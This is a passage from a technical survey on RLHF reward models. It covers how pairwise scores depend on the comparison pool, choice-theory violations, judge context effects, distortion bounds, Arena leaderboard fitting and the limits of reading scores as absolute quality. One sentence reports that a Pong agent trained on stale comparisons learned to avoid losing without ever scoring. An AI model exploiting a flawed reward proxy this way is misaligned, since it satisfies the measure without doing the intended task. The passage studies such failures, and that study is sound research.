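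Making the top 30% more common would instead widen the gap between responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles from 1.76 to 3.67 and would not narrow any gap, but accuracy fell on all three datasets. Better coverage of the test comparisons is therefore a likelier explanation for higher accuracy than wider gaps, although the formula is only approximate for best-vs-random pairs at N = 4. A pool with more poor responses produces more comparisons that include them, and a reward model needs those comparisons to learn which answers are harmful.

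## When the judgement itself changes with what is shown

Unlike in the routes described so far, a judge's opinion of A and B may change when other responses are shown. The pair then has no single win probability for the scores to match.

### Buses and decoys

Suppose half of a town's commuters prefer driving to taking the red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. The drivers keep driving and the other commuters split evenly between the buses, so the car keeps its share of 1/2 and each bus gets 1/4. The odds of choosing the car over the red bus have doubled, although nobody has changed their opinion of either. Luce's rule requires these odds to stay at 1, so it predicts a share of 1/3 for each option. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this kind of counterexample in 1960. Transport researchers call it the red bus/blue bus problem, as Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju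 (2026) note in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*

A new option can make a similar one more popular, rather than taking choices from it as the blue bus does. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) demonstrated this *attraction effect*, or decoy effect, in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. According to Coglode's *Decoy Effect*, a web summary of the experiment, 153 people chose between a five-star restaurant 25 minutes away and a three-star restaurant 5 minutes away. The decoy, a four-star restaurant 35 minutes away, was worse than the five-star restaurant on both counts but had more stars than the nearby one.

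The experiment covered six product categories, including cars, beer and lotteries. *Notes on (Huber et al. 1982)* reports that when a decoy was added, the option that beat it outright gained an average of 9.2 percentage points in share. The gain ranged from 4 to 13 points, depending on the type of decoy. Luce's rule cannot produce any gain, because under it a new option only takes share from the others.

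Later experiments replicated the effect but also found limits to it. Castillo replicated it in a laboratory with stricter controls and financial incentives, but the effect was smaller than in earlier reports. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, linked its size to seven factors, including how well people know the product and how similar the decoy is to its target. *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) reports that the effect typically disappears when people experience the product, for example by tasting a drink, or when a photo conveys the quality of a hotel room.

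Judges of chatbot responses read the responses themselves instead of a table of attributes, so the attraction effect may be weak in reward data. The red bus/blue bus problem is more likely to cause trouble, because it needs only nearly equivalent options, and language models produce many of those.

### Choosing from a list

Judges in reward training often see more than two responses at once. The InstructGPT pairs came from rankings of up to nine responses, and best-of-N pairs come from a judge picking one response from a group. Even judges who see one pair at a time may remember earlier pairs.

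The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to lists. For a single prompt, the probability that a judge picks $y$ from a set $S$ is

$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{z \in S} e^{r(z)}}.$$

A ranking is a series of such choices. The judge picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(y_j)}}.$$

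In the blue-sky example, where A, C and B have strengths of 9, 2 and 1, the ranking A, C, B has probability 9/12 × 2/3 = 0.5.

The model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives at every stage. Dividing $P(y \mid S)$ by $P(y' \mid S)$ cancels the sum and leaves $e^{r(y)-r(y')}$, which does not depend on any other response in $S$. The assumption does not apply when $S$ contains only two responses, because there is no third option.

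### When the minority's favourite scores higher

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, study a case where judges choose from lists and the assumption fails. In their model, responses fall into two categories and there are two types of judge. Each type likes one category, dislikes the other, and picks at random among the responses it likes.

Suppose 60% of judges prefer the first category of response and 40% prefer the second, and a list contains two responses from the first and one from the second. The majority splits its votes evenly between its two responses, so each receives 30% of the choices, while the minority's favourite receives 40%. A reward model that fits the Plackett-Luce formula to these choices scores the minority's favourite higher by log(0.4/0.3) = 0.29. If judges see only one response from each category, the majority's favourite scores higher by log(0.6/0.4)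 = 0.41.

The same vote-splitting determines the result when a language model generates the lists. Among lists that contain both categories, a category gets the higher learned score only if its share of the votes is larger than its average share of the places. In a mixed pair, each category has half of the places, so the majority's favourite always scores higher. In longer lists, a category can score lower because the language model writes it too often. In one simulation by Xu and colleagues, the language model wrote the majority's category 80% of the time. Mixed lists of four then contain that category in 66% of the places on average, which is more than its 60% of the votes. Training on larger sets led the model to write what the majority disliked, whereas it wrote what they liked after training on pairs.

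They also tested the effect with real text, using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also played the judges: it received an instruction to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. There were two training sets of 800 queries each:

- In one, every query contained one response from each model.
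- In the other, every query contained one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses.

The simulated judges picked a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time in both conditions. Luce's rule implies that adding two more GPT-4 responses should have reduced the choices of GPT-3.5 from 30% to 12.5%. (The paper's own illustration starts from 40% and gives 2/3 for the new share, but the correct figure is 2/11.)

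Xu and colleagues trained reward models based on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs, each with one response from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. The reward model trained on pairs almost always scored the GPT-4 response higher, and matched the judges' choice about 70% of the time. The one trained on sets of four tended to score the GPT-3.5 response higher, and its accuracy fell below 50%. Because every set of four had three GPT-4 responses, GPT-4 needed more than 75% of the votes to score higher than GPT-3.5, so a 70% majority was not enough.

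Xu and colleagues report results for only one prompt, though they say that others gave similar results. They also chose the three-to-one composition, which puts the majority at a disadvantage. The experiment therefore shows that the failure can occur in a real network, but not how common it is.

### Pairs that come from lists

Xu and colleagues state that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the usual pipeline, which fits a reward model to pairwise comparisons. They also suggest that developers could convert a choice from a list into several pairs, which might be more robust. Whether this helps depends on what the judges did with the list. Suppose 70% of judges prefer any GPT-4 response to any GPT-3.5 response, 30% have the opposite preference, and all of them are indifferent between responses from the same source. The fitted gaps are:

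| Responses shown | Judge's task | Data used for training | GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | Pick the better one | The pair | +0.85 |
| Three GPT-4, one GPT-3.5 | Pick the best | The choice from four | −0.25 |
| Three GPT-4, one GPT-3.5 | Pick the best | Winner paired with each of the others | −0.25 |
| Three GPT-4, one GPT-3.5 | Rank all four | All six pairs | +0.85 |
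| Three GPT-4, one GPT-3.5 | Rank all four | The whole ranking | +1.37 |

Pairing the winner with each of the other responses reproduces the failure exactly. When a judge picks the GPT-3.5 response, the conversion records three wins over GPT-4 responses. When a judge picks a GPT-4 response, it records only one win over GPT-3.5 and two over the other GPT-4 responses. For every 100 judges, GPT-3.5 therefore wins 90 of the mixed pairs and GPT-4 wins 70. Pairing the winner with one random other response gives the same ratio. Best-of-N selection can therefore reverse a majority preference when judges disagree, even though the training data consists entirely of pairs.

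Full rankings avoid the reversal because every judge then contributes three verdicts between the two sources. This works only if each judge's order of preference does not change with the list. If seeing C changes how a judge ranks A and B, the pairs taken from that ranking will include the change. Suppose A beats B in 60% of the lists that also contain C and in 50% of those that contain D. If four fifths of the lists contain C and the rest contain D, A's recorded win rate is 58% and the gap between their scores is 0.32. If the proportions are reversed, the win rate is 52% and the gap is 0.08.

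### Measurements of judges

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this directly with AI judges. They asked two Llama 3 models to order three responses to a prompt from UltraFeedback, and then replaced the third response. The order of the other two reversed in the following percentages of cases:

| Judge | Third response listed last | Third response listed first |
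|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Some of these reversals may be noise, since the study does not report how often a judge orders the same three responses differently when shown them again.

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) did measure such a baseline, though for unrelated items instead of rival responses. Five small open-weight models graded student answers and flagged harmful comments in batches of 25. Moving the items to different random batches changed 11–22% of the decisions, which was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than trivial changes such as rewording the instruction did. Most of the effect came from the order of the items and each item's position. The identity of the other items accounted for 11–22% of the underlying variation between batches. Larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed fewer decisions (6–15%).

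Reversal rates can also make the effect on scores look larger than it is. Xie and Alanwar show that if a decision depends on whether an underlying score passes the median, a context effect that makes up 1% of the variance in those scores flips 4.5% of decisions. The flips are mostly close calls, where the score gaps are small.

Rajput and colleagues studied the direction of such shifts in Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. Jev classified short texts, such as questions from bank customers. When they added a paraphrase of the strongest wrong label, the correct label's average probability barely changed, from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas Luce's rule predicts a drop to about 0.49. The paraphrase took most of its probability from the label it paraphrased, much as the blue bus takes passengers from the red one. They found no attraction effect. Classifying texts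 differs from judging responses, but the result suggests that similar options are a greater concern than decoys for AI judges too.

Other studies compare verdicts on pairs with scores that a judge gives to each response alone. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), with GPT-5-Chat as the judge, the higher-scoring response also won the direct comparison in 77.7% of cases when the responses differed clearly in quality, but in only 41.5% when they were close. The second figure is below the 50% expected by chance, probably because many of the single scores were tied. In *TrustJudge* (2025), Wang, Song and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to coarse scales. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, single scores and pairwise verdicts conflicted in 23.3% of cases on a five-point scale. The rate fell to 14.9% when they used a finer scale and averaged scores over the judge's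 probabilities.

Seeing responses side by side can also make judges more sensitive to superficial differences. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing response in each pair to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its content. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of those based on separate scores. The separate scores may be more stable partly because they distinguish poorly between good and bad responses. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that some judges gave even rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 when scoring them alone.

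Human raters' judgements also change with what they are shown. *SAM Audio* (2025), which describes an audio model, reports that raters gave an output lower absolute scores when they heard it beside a better one. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), people judging aesthetic quality agreed more closely when they compared pairs than when they gave separate ratings. Each person's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 for pairs and 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings.

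### Judges who see only two responses

Pairwise verdicts can differ from separate scores without creating menu dependence. If B looks worse beside A than it does alone, that contrast is part of A's probability of beating B every time judges compare the two, and the other responses in the dataset do not affect it.

But a judge may apply different criteria to different pairs, such as accuracy when comparing A with B and length when comparing B with C. Each pair then has a fixed win probability, but the odds may fail the triangle test, so the fitted scores depend on which pairs are common. There is some evidence that AI judges do this. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that contradictions between the two presentation orders fell by 16.1% when the judge wrote one set of criteria per question and used it for every pair. The number of verdicts that would have to change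 to produce a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. Tripathi and colleagues found transitivity violations in 10.8% of cases with Llama 3 8B and 7.6% with the 70B model, though noisy verdicts can also cause such violations.

Earlier pairs could also influence how later ones are judged. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) found that the earlier items in a conversation changed an AI judge's probability of answering "no" by about five percentage points on average, and by more when the judge was uncertain. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), a human annotator reported giving lower subjectivity scores after reading several highly subjective texts in a row. Both studies concern judgements of single items. If a judge of pairs simply becomes stricter, it may rate both responses lower without changing the verdict. The verdict is more likely to change if earlier pairs alter the judge's criteria.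 *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes this plausible by arguing that annotators may form their preferences on the spot when a task is ambiguous or involves values.

The evidence that the display changes judges' preferences is therefore fairly good for lists but weak for isolated pairs. None of these studies tests pairs directly by showing judges the same two responses after different earlier pairs. The evidence on lists still matters for much pairwise data, because a record with one chosen and one rejected response looks the same whether the judge saw two responses or nine.

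## What the dependence does to trained models and leaderboards

Menu dependence matters if it changes what a trained model writes or which model ranks first on a leaderboard. In training, the language model can change only a limited amount, so it may be unable to produce the responses that dominated the comparisons. On a leaderboard, the set of competitors keeps changing.

### From scores to a trained model

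Developers adjust a language model to raise the average score of its responses, minus a penalty for moving away from the *reference policy*, the model from which this stage of training starts. For a single prompt, the trained model $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \alpha\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. Halpern and colleagues give the exact solution for a model that can produce any distribution of responses:

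$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

The prompt offset cancels here too, so only score gaps matter. Training multiplies the odds of writing one response rather than another by $e^{\text{gap}/\alpha}$. In the example with five judges and three colours, red led blue by 0.31 when the colours had equal shares of the pool. That gap multiplies the odds of red over blue by 1.4 if $\alpha$ is 1, and by 22 if $\alpha$ is 0.1. So when the penalty is weak (small $\alpha$), a small error in a gap can change the output a lot.

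The result of training also depends on each response's starting probability. If the reference policy almost never writes the top-scoring response, that response may stay rare, and training mostly shifts probability among the others.

### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues measure harm to users by *distortion*. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y)-u(z)))$. The number $\beta$ describes how reliably choices follow utilities. If a user picks the worst possible response over the best in 1% of comparisons, $\beta$ is about 4.6.

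Write $U(\pi)$ for the utility that model $\pi$ delivers on average across users. The distortion of a training method is

$$\sup\;\frac{\max_{\pi'} U(\pi')}{U(\pi_{\text{trained}})},$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over all models within the permitted distance of the reference policy. The supremum is over user populations, reference policies and distance limits. A distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, users get a third of the average utility that was achievable. The definition assumes unlimited comparisons, so more data of the same kind can't reduce it.

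The definition uses a fixed distance limit instead of a penalty, but Gölz and colleagues prove that every penalty strength gives the same result as some limit. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as training with a separate reward model.

### How training can pick the worse response

Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, here called X, Y and Z, and two types of user. With $\beta = 5$, their formulas give these utilities:

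| Users | Share | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 93.7% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 6.3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.187 | 0.063 | 0.937 |

X is three times as good as Y on average and beats it in 69% of direct comparisons. But Y beats Z more often than X does, 6.9% of the time compared with 4.8%. The minority almost always picks Y over Z, while the majority rarely picks either X or Y over Z.

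Since scores follow the pool win rate, Y scores higher than X once Z makes up more than 90% of the pool. If Z makes up 98% and X and Y make up 1% each, Y's score is 0.28 higher than X's. The scores then predict that Y beats X 57% of the time, but the true figure is 31%. Fitting the pairs that include Z more accurately makes the fit less accurate on the rare X–Y pair.

This error does harm in the construction because the trained model cannot switch to Z, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. The reference policy almost never writes Z, and it writes X and Y about equally often. The trained model's distance from the reference policy is limited to $\log 2$, just enough to move all the probability from an even split onto X or Y. Training moves it to Y, although X would give users three times the average utility.

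How rare Z has to be is important for judging the example. Solving the training problem for several starting probabilities, with the same scores and the same limit, gives:

| Starting probability of Z | Best achievable utility divided by utility after training |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 2.0 |
| Approaching zero | 3.0 |

If Z starts with a probability of one in a thousand, training raises it to about 16%, which makes up for most of the mistake about X and Y. Serious harm therefore requires a kind of answer that dominates the comparisons but that the model being trained almost never produces. This could happen if the comparisons came from a different model.

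### The bounds

Without a distance limit, training puts all the probability on the response with the highest pool win rate. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is then at most

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}\right)^2,$$

which grows with the square of $\beta$, and that it is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 4.6$, their formulas put it between 3.1 and 5.5. Some loss is unavoidable. If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below 2.3 at this $\beta$ when there are many responses.

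With a distance limit, the distortion of reward-based training grows at least exponentially in $\beta$. The utilities in the three-response construction differ by a factor of $e^\beta/(10\beta)$, which is only 2.2 at $\beta = 4.6$ but 220 at $\beta = 10$. At $\beta = 10$, a user would pick the worst response over the best about once in 22,000 comparisons. The exponential growth therefore matters most when individual users are very consistent but disagree with one another.

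These bounds assume that both responses in a pair come independently from one pool. If the pairing is correlated, no bound depending on $\beta$ alone exists. The proof uses a chain of responses and three equally common types of user. To make the next response in the chain, it takes the type that likes the current response most and cuts that type's utility to zero, then raises the utility of each of the other two types by less than half as much. With $\beta = 5$, the chain begins as follows:

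| Response | Utilities of the three types | Average | Wins against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.333 | |
| 2 | 0, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.325 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.21, 0, 0.70 | 0.305 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.51, 0.29, 0 | 0.265 | 55% |
| 5 | 0, 0.51, 0.22 | 0.244 | 53% |

Each response narrowly beats the one before it but is worse on average. If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours, the scores rise along the chain, and training selects for the last response. The fifth response scores 0.43 above the first, which predicts that it wins 61% of their direct comparisons, but it wins 41%. As the chain gets longer, the average utility of its last response approaches zero. A developer who compared each new model's outputs only with those of its predecessor would collect comparisons in this pattern.

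All these results describe worst cases. Gölz and colleagues chose the users, the comparisons and the reference policy to make the loss as large as possible, so the bounds do not estimate the loss in an ordinary training run. The exponential bound also relies on a large difference between the response pool and the reference policy. If the two are the same, the only lower bound Gölz and colleagues know is the one without a distance limit, and they leave the exact distortion open.

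### A more favourable result

Reward-based training has produced useful chatbots despite these results. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, offer an explanation based on how developers collect labels. They assume that exactly one labeller compares each pair of responses to a given prompt, though different labellers may judge different pairs.

Each recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, and all responses face the same number of opponents, so the scores rank responses by number of wins. A response that wins all its comparisons gets the top score, and if the verdicts agree with a single ranking, the scores reproduce it. Neither result holds for general preference data, where a response can beat every rival by a majority and still have a lower pool win rate than another response.

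The assumption is realistic for some datasets, such as the InstructGPT rankings, which produce one verdict for every pair. It also holds trivially when a prompt has only two responses, as in much reward data.

But the "majority" in this theorem is a single recorded verdict, which may differ from the view of most users. In the colour example, blue beats each of the other colours by three judges to two. If the developer picks one judge at random for each pair, blue wins both its comparisons with probability 0.36 and red wins both of its own with probability 0.40. Otherwise the verdicts form a cycle and all three scores are equal. The theorem holds in every case, including those where the majority's favourite does not come top.

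A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. Over many similar prompts, red would win 1.4 of its two comparisons on average and blue 1.2, so a network that treats these prompts alike would score red higher, which restores the ranking by pool win rate. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", because it results from the cost of hiring more than one labeller per comparison. They recommend training on the majority's choice if developers do collect several labels.

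The assumption does not rule out the failure in the three-response construction either. In their full proof, Gölz and colleagues replace Z with many equivalent copies (at least 594 when $\beta = 5$) and sample all responses equally often. If one labeller compared each pair once, Y would win about 41 comparisons on average and X about 29, so Y would usually score higher. The theorem does not rule this out because the copies of Z beat one another at random, which leaves no overall winner and no consistent ranking.

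The two papers also measure success differently. Xiao and colleagues ask whether the scores respect majorities, while distortion concerns average utility, which can favour a response that a minority likes very much. Their result makes it less surprising that training often works when the verdicts on a prompt are consistent, but it doesn't show that the scores are unaffected by changes in the pool when users disagree.

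### When the model moves away from its pool

Training changes the responses the reward model scores. The comparisons usually come from an earlier model, and as training proceeds, the new model writes fewer of the responses that scored badly. Those responses may have determined how the remaining ones ranked.

The colour example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first model writes red 20% of the time, blue 20% and green 60%. Green is so common that red scores 1.10 above blue. Training with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives a model that writes red 86% of the time, blue 10% and green 4%. Green's share is now far below the 20% at which red and blue swap ranks. If the developer asked the same judges to compare the new model's outputs, the refitted scores would put blue 0.33 above red. A developer who kept the old reward model would keep reinforcing red because of comparisons with green, which the model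 now rarely writes.

If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, fresh comparisons would leave the target gaps unchanged and only make the estimates for the new outputs more precise. That gain in precision can be large. Christiano and colleagues compared collecting judgements throughout training with collecting them all at the start, and the reward models trained only on early judgements performed poorly. In the Atari game Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

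This test is good evidence for refreshing the comparisons but weak evidence of menu dependence. Its verdicts came from the tasks' true rewards, so there was no disagreement to resolve. The early reward model failed because its training comparisons did not include the situations that the trained player later reached. To isolate menu dependence, an experiment would have to keep two outputs fixed and measure the gap between their scores before and after the developer replaced the other comparisons.

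Collecting fresh comparisons from the current model also reduces the mismatch behind the exponential bound. The score still depends on the comparison pool, however, because each round ranks responses against what the current model writes.

### Leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, scores whole models instead of single responses, and each score averages over all the prompts users send. The menu is the list of models together with how often each pair is compared.

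Arena converts the fitted Bradley-Terry scores to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. As with reward scores, the zero point is a convention. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that Arena set the zero point by assigning 1,114 points to an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, and that it counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

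Under the sampling rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles involve only such models. A public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. A version dated 30 April 2026 has the same rules. The adjustments could include the oversampling of new and highly ranked models that Gölz and colleagues reported.

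Arena also says it reweights the votes so that scores remain unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities. LMArena's software description, *Arena-Rank*, says the reweighting ensures that models with fewer battles are treated fairly. Reweighting can approximate the fit that a fixed sampling scheme would have produced, such as one in which every pair meets equally often. But if the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold, a different scheme would give different scores. Reweighting also can't correct for which models are on the list.

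That list changes often. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records at least four additions to the text leaderboard in October 2026, and Arena may retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears. The voting conditions have changed too. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary chat sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models, and since May these votes have counted towards the scores. In these battles, models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier turns had an advantage, as did the answer on the left. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit. The company effect shows that verdicts on a pair can depend on the earlier turns, although a model may also be better at continuing a conversation that resembles its own.

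### How well one score per model fits the votes

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested the Bradley-Terry model on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. It compared how often a model beat a related model with the win rate implied by their results against other opponents. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

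To measure the pattern, they allowed the score gap between related models to count for more than the same gap between unrelated ones. They estimated the following multipliers:

| Relation between the models | Votes from 2023–2024 | Votes from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Same company, different generation | 1.12 | 1.17 |

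A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. This is likely because similar models differ in only a few respects, so users' varied tastes cancel out and the better model wins more consistently. In the 2025 votes, similarity of wording predicted the effect so well that knowing the models' family added little. The 2025 estimates are less certain because that dataset has far fewer votes.

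This is a systematic failure of the odds test, so a model's score depends on how many of its votes come from battles with its relatives. The effect on the ranking is small. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for family relations in the larger dataset, the average model moved by 2.2 points, the largest move was 8 points, and no model moved more than three places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, whose direct results agreed closely on average with those implied by shared opponents. In the 2025 data, a correction based on the similarity of the answers moved some models by up to 21 points, enough to change a 50% win rate to 53%.

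They changed the formula but kept the same competitors, so these figures do not measure how the other scores change when a model joins or leaves. The simulations of cloned entries come closer to measuring this.

The leaderboard is less reliable for predicting a particular match, such as a new version against the old one. Bakshi and colleagues found, in simulations based on their fit, that about 260 votes comparing two models directly estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes from matches against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points no matter how many there were, because the error comes from the formula.

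A similar problem might affect reward models. Two responses from the same language model are often near-copies, and reward datasets may mix such pairs with pairs from different models. If judges separate near-copies more decisively, the fitted gaps in reward would depend on the mix of pairs. In a dataset of human preferences between text summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs from the same model, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone. They treat the problem in reward models as an open hypothesis, both because of this result and because a reward score applies to a single response to one prompt, while a leaderboard score averages over prompts.

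## Can the score be read as an absolute measure of quality?

People use reward scores to put two responses to the same prompt in order, to judge how much better one of them is, to compare responses to different prompts, and to decide whether a response is good enough to use. Pairwise training supports these four readings to very different degrees:

| Reading | Example | What unlimited pairwise data determine | What a developer has to add |
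|---|---|---|---|
| Order within a prompt | A is better than B | The order, though it can depend on the menu when judges disagree | A choice of menu, if judges disagree |
| Size of a gap within a prompt | A is much better than B | How reliably judges prefer A to B, if the Bradley-Terry model holds | Evidence of how much the difference matters |
| Comparison across prompts | This answer about the sky is better than that answer about tax law | Nothing | Judgements that link the two prompts |
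| Threshold | This answer is good enough to send | Nothing | A fixed point of known quality |

Zhao accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device".

Even a perfectly fitted gap measures how often judges agree, not how much they care about the difference. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the only difference is an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly every judge picks the better response in both cases. If 99% do in each, the Bradley-Terry gap is 4.60 for both pairs.

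### The best of a bad pool

Suppose three answers to a question about a drug all recommend a dangerous dose, but some are written more clearly than others. If the three pairwise win probabilities match those for A, B and C in the blue-sky example, with the clearest answer in A's place, the fitted score gaps are identical. The clearest dangerous answer then scores 2.20 higher than the lowest-scoring one, the same gap as between A and B.

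The usual penalty on large scores fixes the prompt offset and makes the scores for the two prompts even more alike. With free scores, the penalty is smallest when each prompt's scores average zero. The best explanation of why the sky is blue and the best of the dangerous answers then both score 1.23.

This matters when a developer samples N responses from a language model and sends the user the one with the highest score. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that this response may be only the "least bad" option. They tested this on film reviews written by a small language model, Gemma 3 270M. A sentiment classifier stood in for human judges, and a positive review counted as acceptable. The simulated labellers could also reject both responses, which gave the learned score a meaningful zero.

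Even with that zero in place, the number of unacceptable winners with scores above zero rose from 104 to 210 as N rose from 1 to 32, although average quality improved. A larger group gives the reward model more chances to overrate a response. If every response to a hard prompt is unacceptable, and each has an independent 10% chance of scoring above zero by mistake, at least one of 32 will do so 97% of the time.

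Rho and Lee therefore raised the threshold with N, from 0.26 for 4 responses to 0.75 for 32. They cut the false acceptances at N = 32 from 210 to 63 by checking the best response so far after each batch of 16 and stopping once it passed. The experiment is small and its judges are simulated, but with any imperfect score, a cutoff that works for single responses is too lenient for the best of many.

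### Why scores from different prompts look comparable

In practice, a reward model's scores for different prompts often fall in a similar range, and a good answer to one prompt may well outscore a poor answer to another. This happens because the same network scores every prompt, often through a final layer that Lambert describes as small and linear.

A simplified version shows what the comparisons teach this layer. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be a list of features of prompt $x$ and response $y$, and let the score be the weighted sum $w\cdot\phi(x,y)$. For one verdict, the gradient of the loss is

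$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = -\big(1-\sigma(\text{gap})\big)\,\big[\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)\big].$$

A feature that has the same value for both responses disappears from the bracket. Its weight gets no information from the verdict.

Suppose the score is $4a + bm$, where $a$ is an answer's accuracy from 0 to 1 and $m$ is 1 for every answer to a medical prompt and 0 otherwise. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, $bm$ adds the same amount to both scores, so the network can learn the weight of 4, which then applies to all prompts, but not $b$. An answer about the sky with accuracy 0.9 scores 3.6, and a medical answer with accuracy 0.6 scores 2.4 if $b=0$ but 4.4 if $b=2$. Both values of $b$ fit every verdict equally well, so $b$ stays at its starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training penalises large weights.

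Scores are therefore comparable across prompts to the extent that the same features indicate quality for every prompt and the leftover weights happen to be harmless. A full network mixes prompt and response features in its earlier layers, so training on pairs also moves the offsets, and the loss does not correct them if they move the wrong way.

Whitfill and Slocum measured a related property, whether score gaps track how strongly people prefer one response to another across prompts. They asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. In one pair, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the improvement was worth 6.34. In another, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly but one was more formal, and the improvement was worth 0.13.

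They then trained one model on these amounts and another on ordinary verdicts, using direct preference optimisation for the second. On held-out pairs, the model trained on amounts had a 56% lower squared error in predicting what people would pay, so ordinary verdicts leave out a lot of information about how strong a preference is. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because the first model was trained in the test's units and pairwise scores have different ones. The test also measures only gaps within pairs, so it can't be used to check whether the prompt offsets are right.

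Whitfill and Slocum add that the amounts cluster more tightly than a logistic distribution would, and take this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. That argument is weak because the model implies logistic noise in repeated judgements of one pair, but allows the gaps to follow any distribution across different pairs.

A direct way to learn the offsets is to have judges compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons for another reason, that they should produce fewer labelling errors. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, and larger differences are easier to see. Suppose the difference in quality between two responses to the same prompt is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and judges follow the Bradley-Terry model. They then pick the better response 67% of the time. If average quality also varies between prompts,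 enough to double that variance for cross-prompt pairs, they pick the better response in those pairs 73% of the time.

The argument assumes that judges compare responses to different prompts as reliably as responses to the same prompt. That seems doubtful when one response explains the sky and the other gives tax advice, because the judge must first decide whether "better" means more accurate, more useful or closer to the best possible answer.

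### What each use needs

Liu and colleagues group the applications of reward models into guiding a language model's output at the time of use, selecting training data, and reinforcement learning. Whether the arbitrary parts of the score matter depends on the application:

| Use | Reading it relies on | Effect of a prompt offset | Effect of doubling every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of N responses | Order within a prompt | None | None |
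| Keep training examples above a fixed cutoff | Comparison across prompts | Changes which examples pass | Changes which examples pass, unless the cutoff is zero |
| Compare two models by average score | Gap sizes | None, if both models answer the same prompts | Doubles the difference |
| Refuse to answer if the best score is too low | Threshold | Changes which prompts get an answer | Changes which prompts get an answer, unless the threshold is zero |
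| Train a language model with a distance penalty | Gap sizes | None | Same as halving the penalty |

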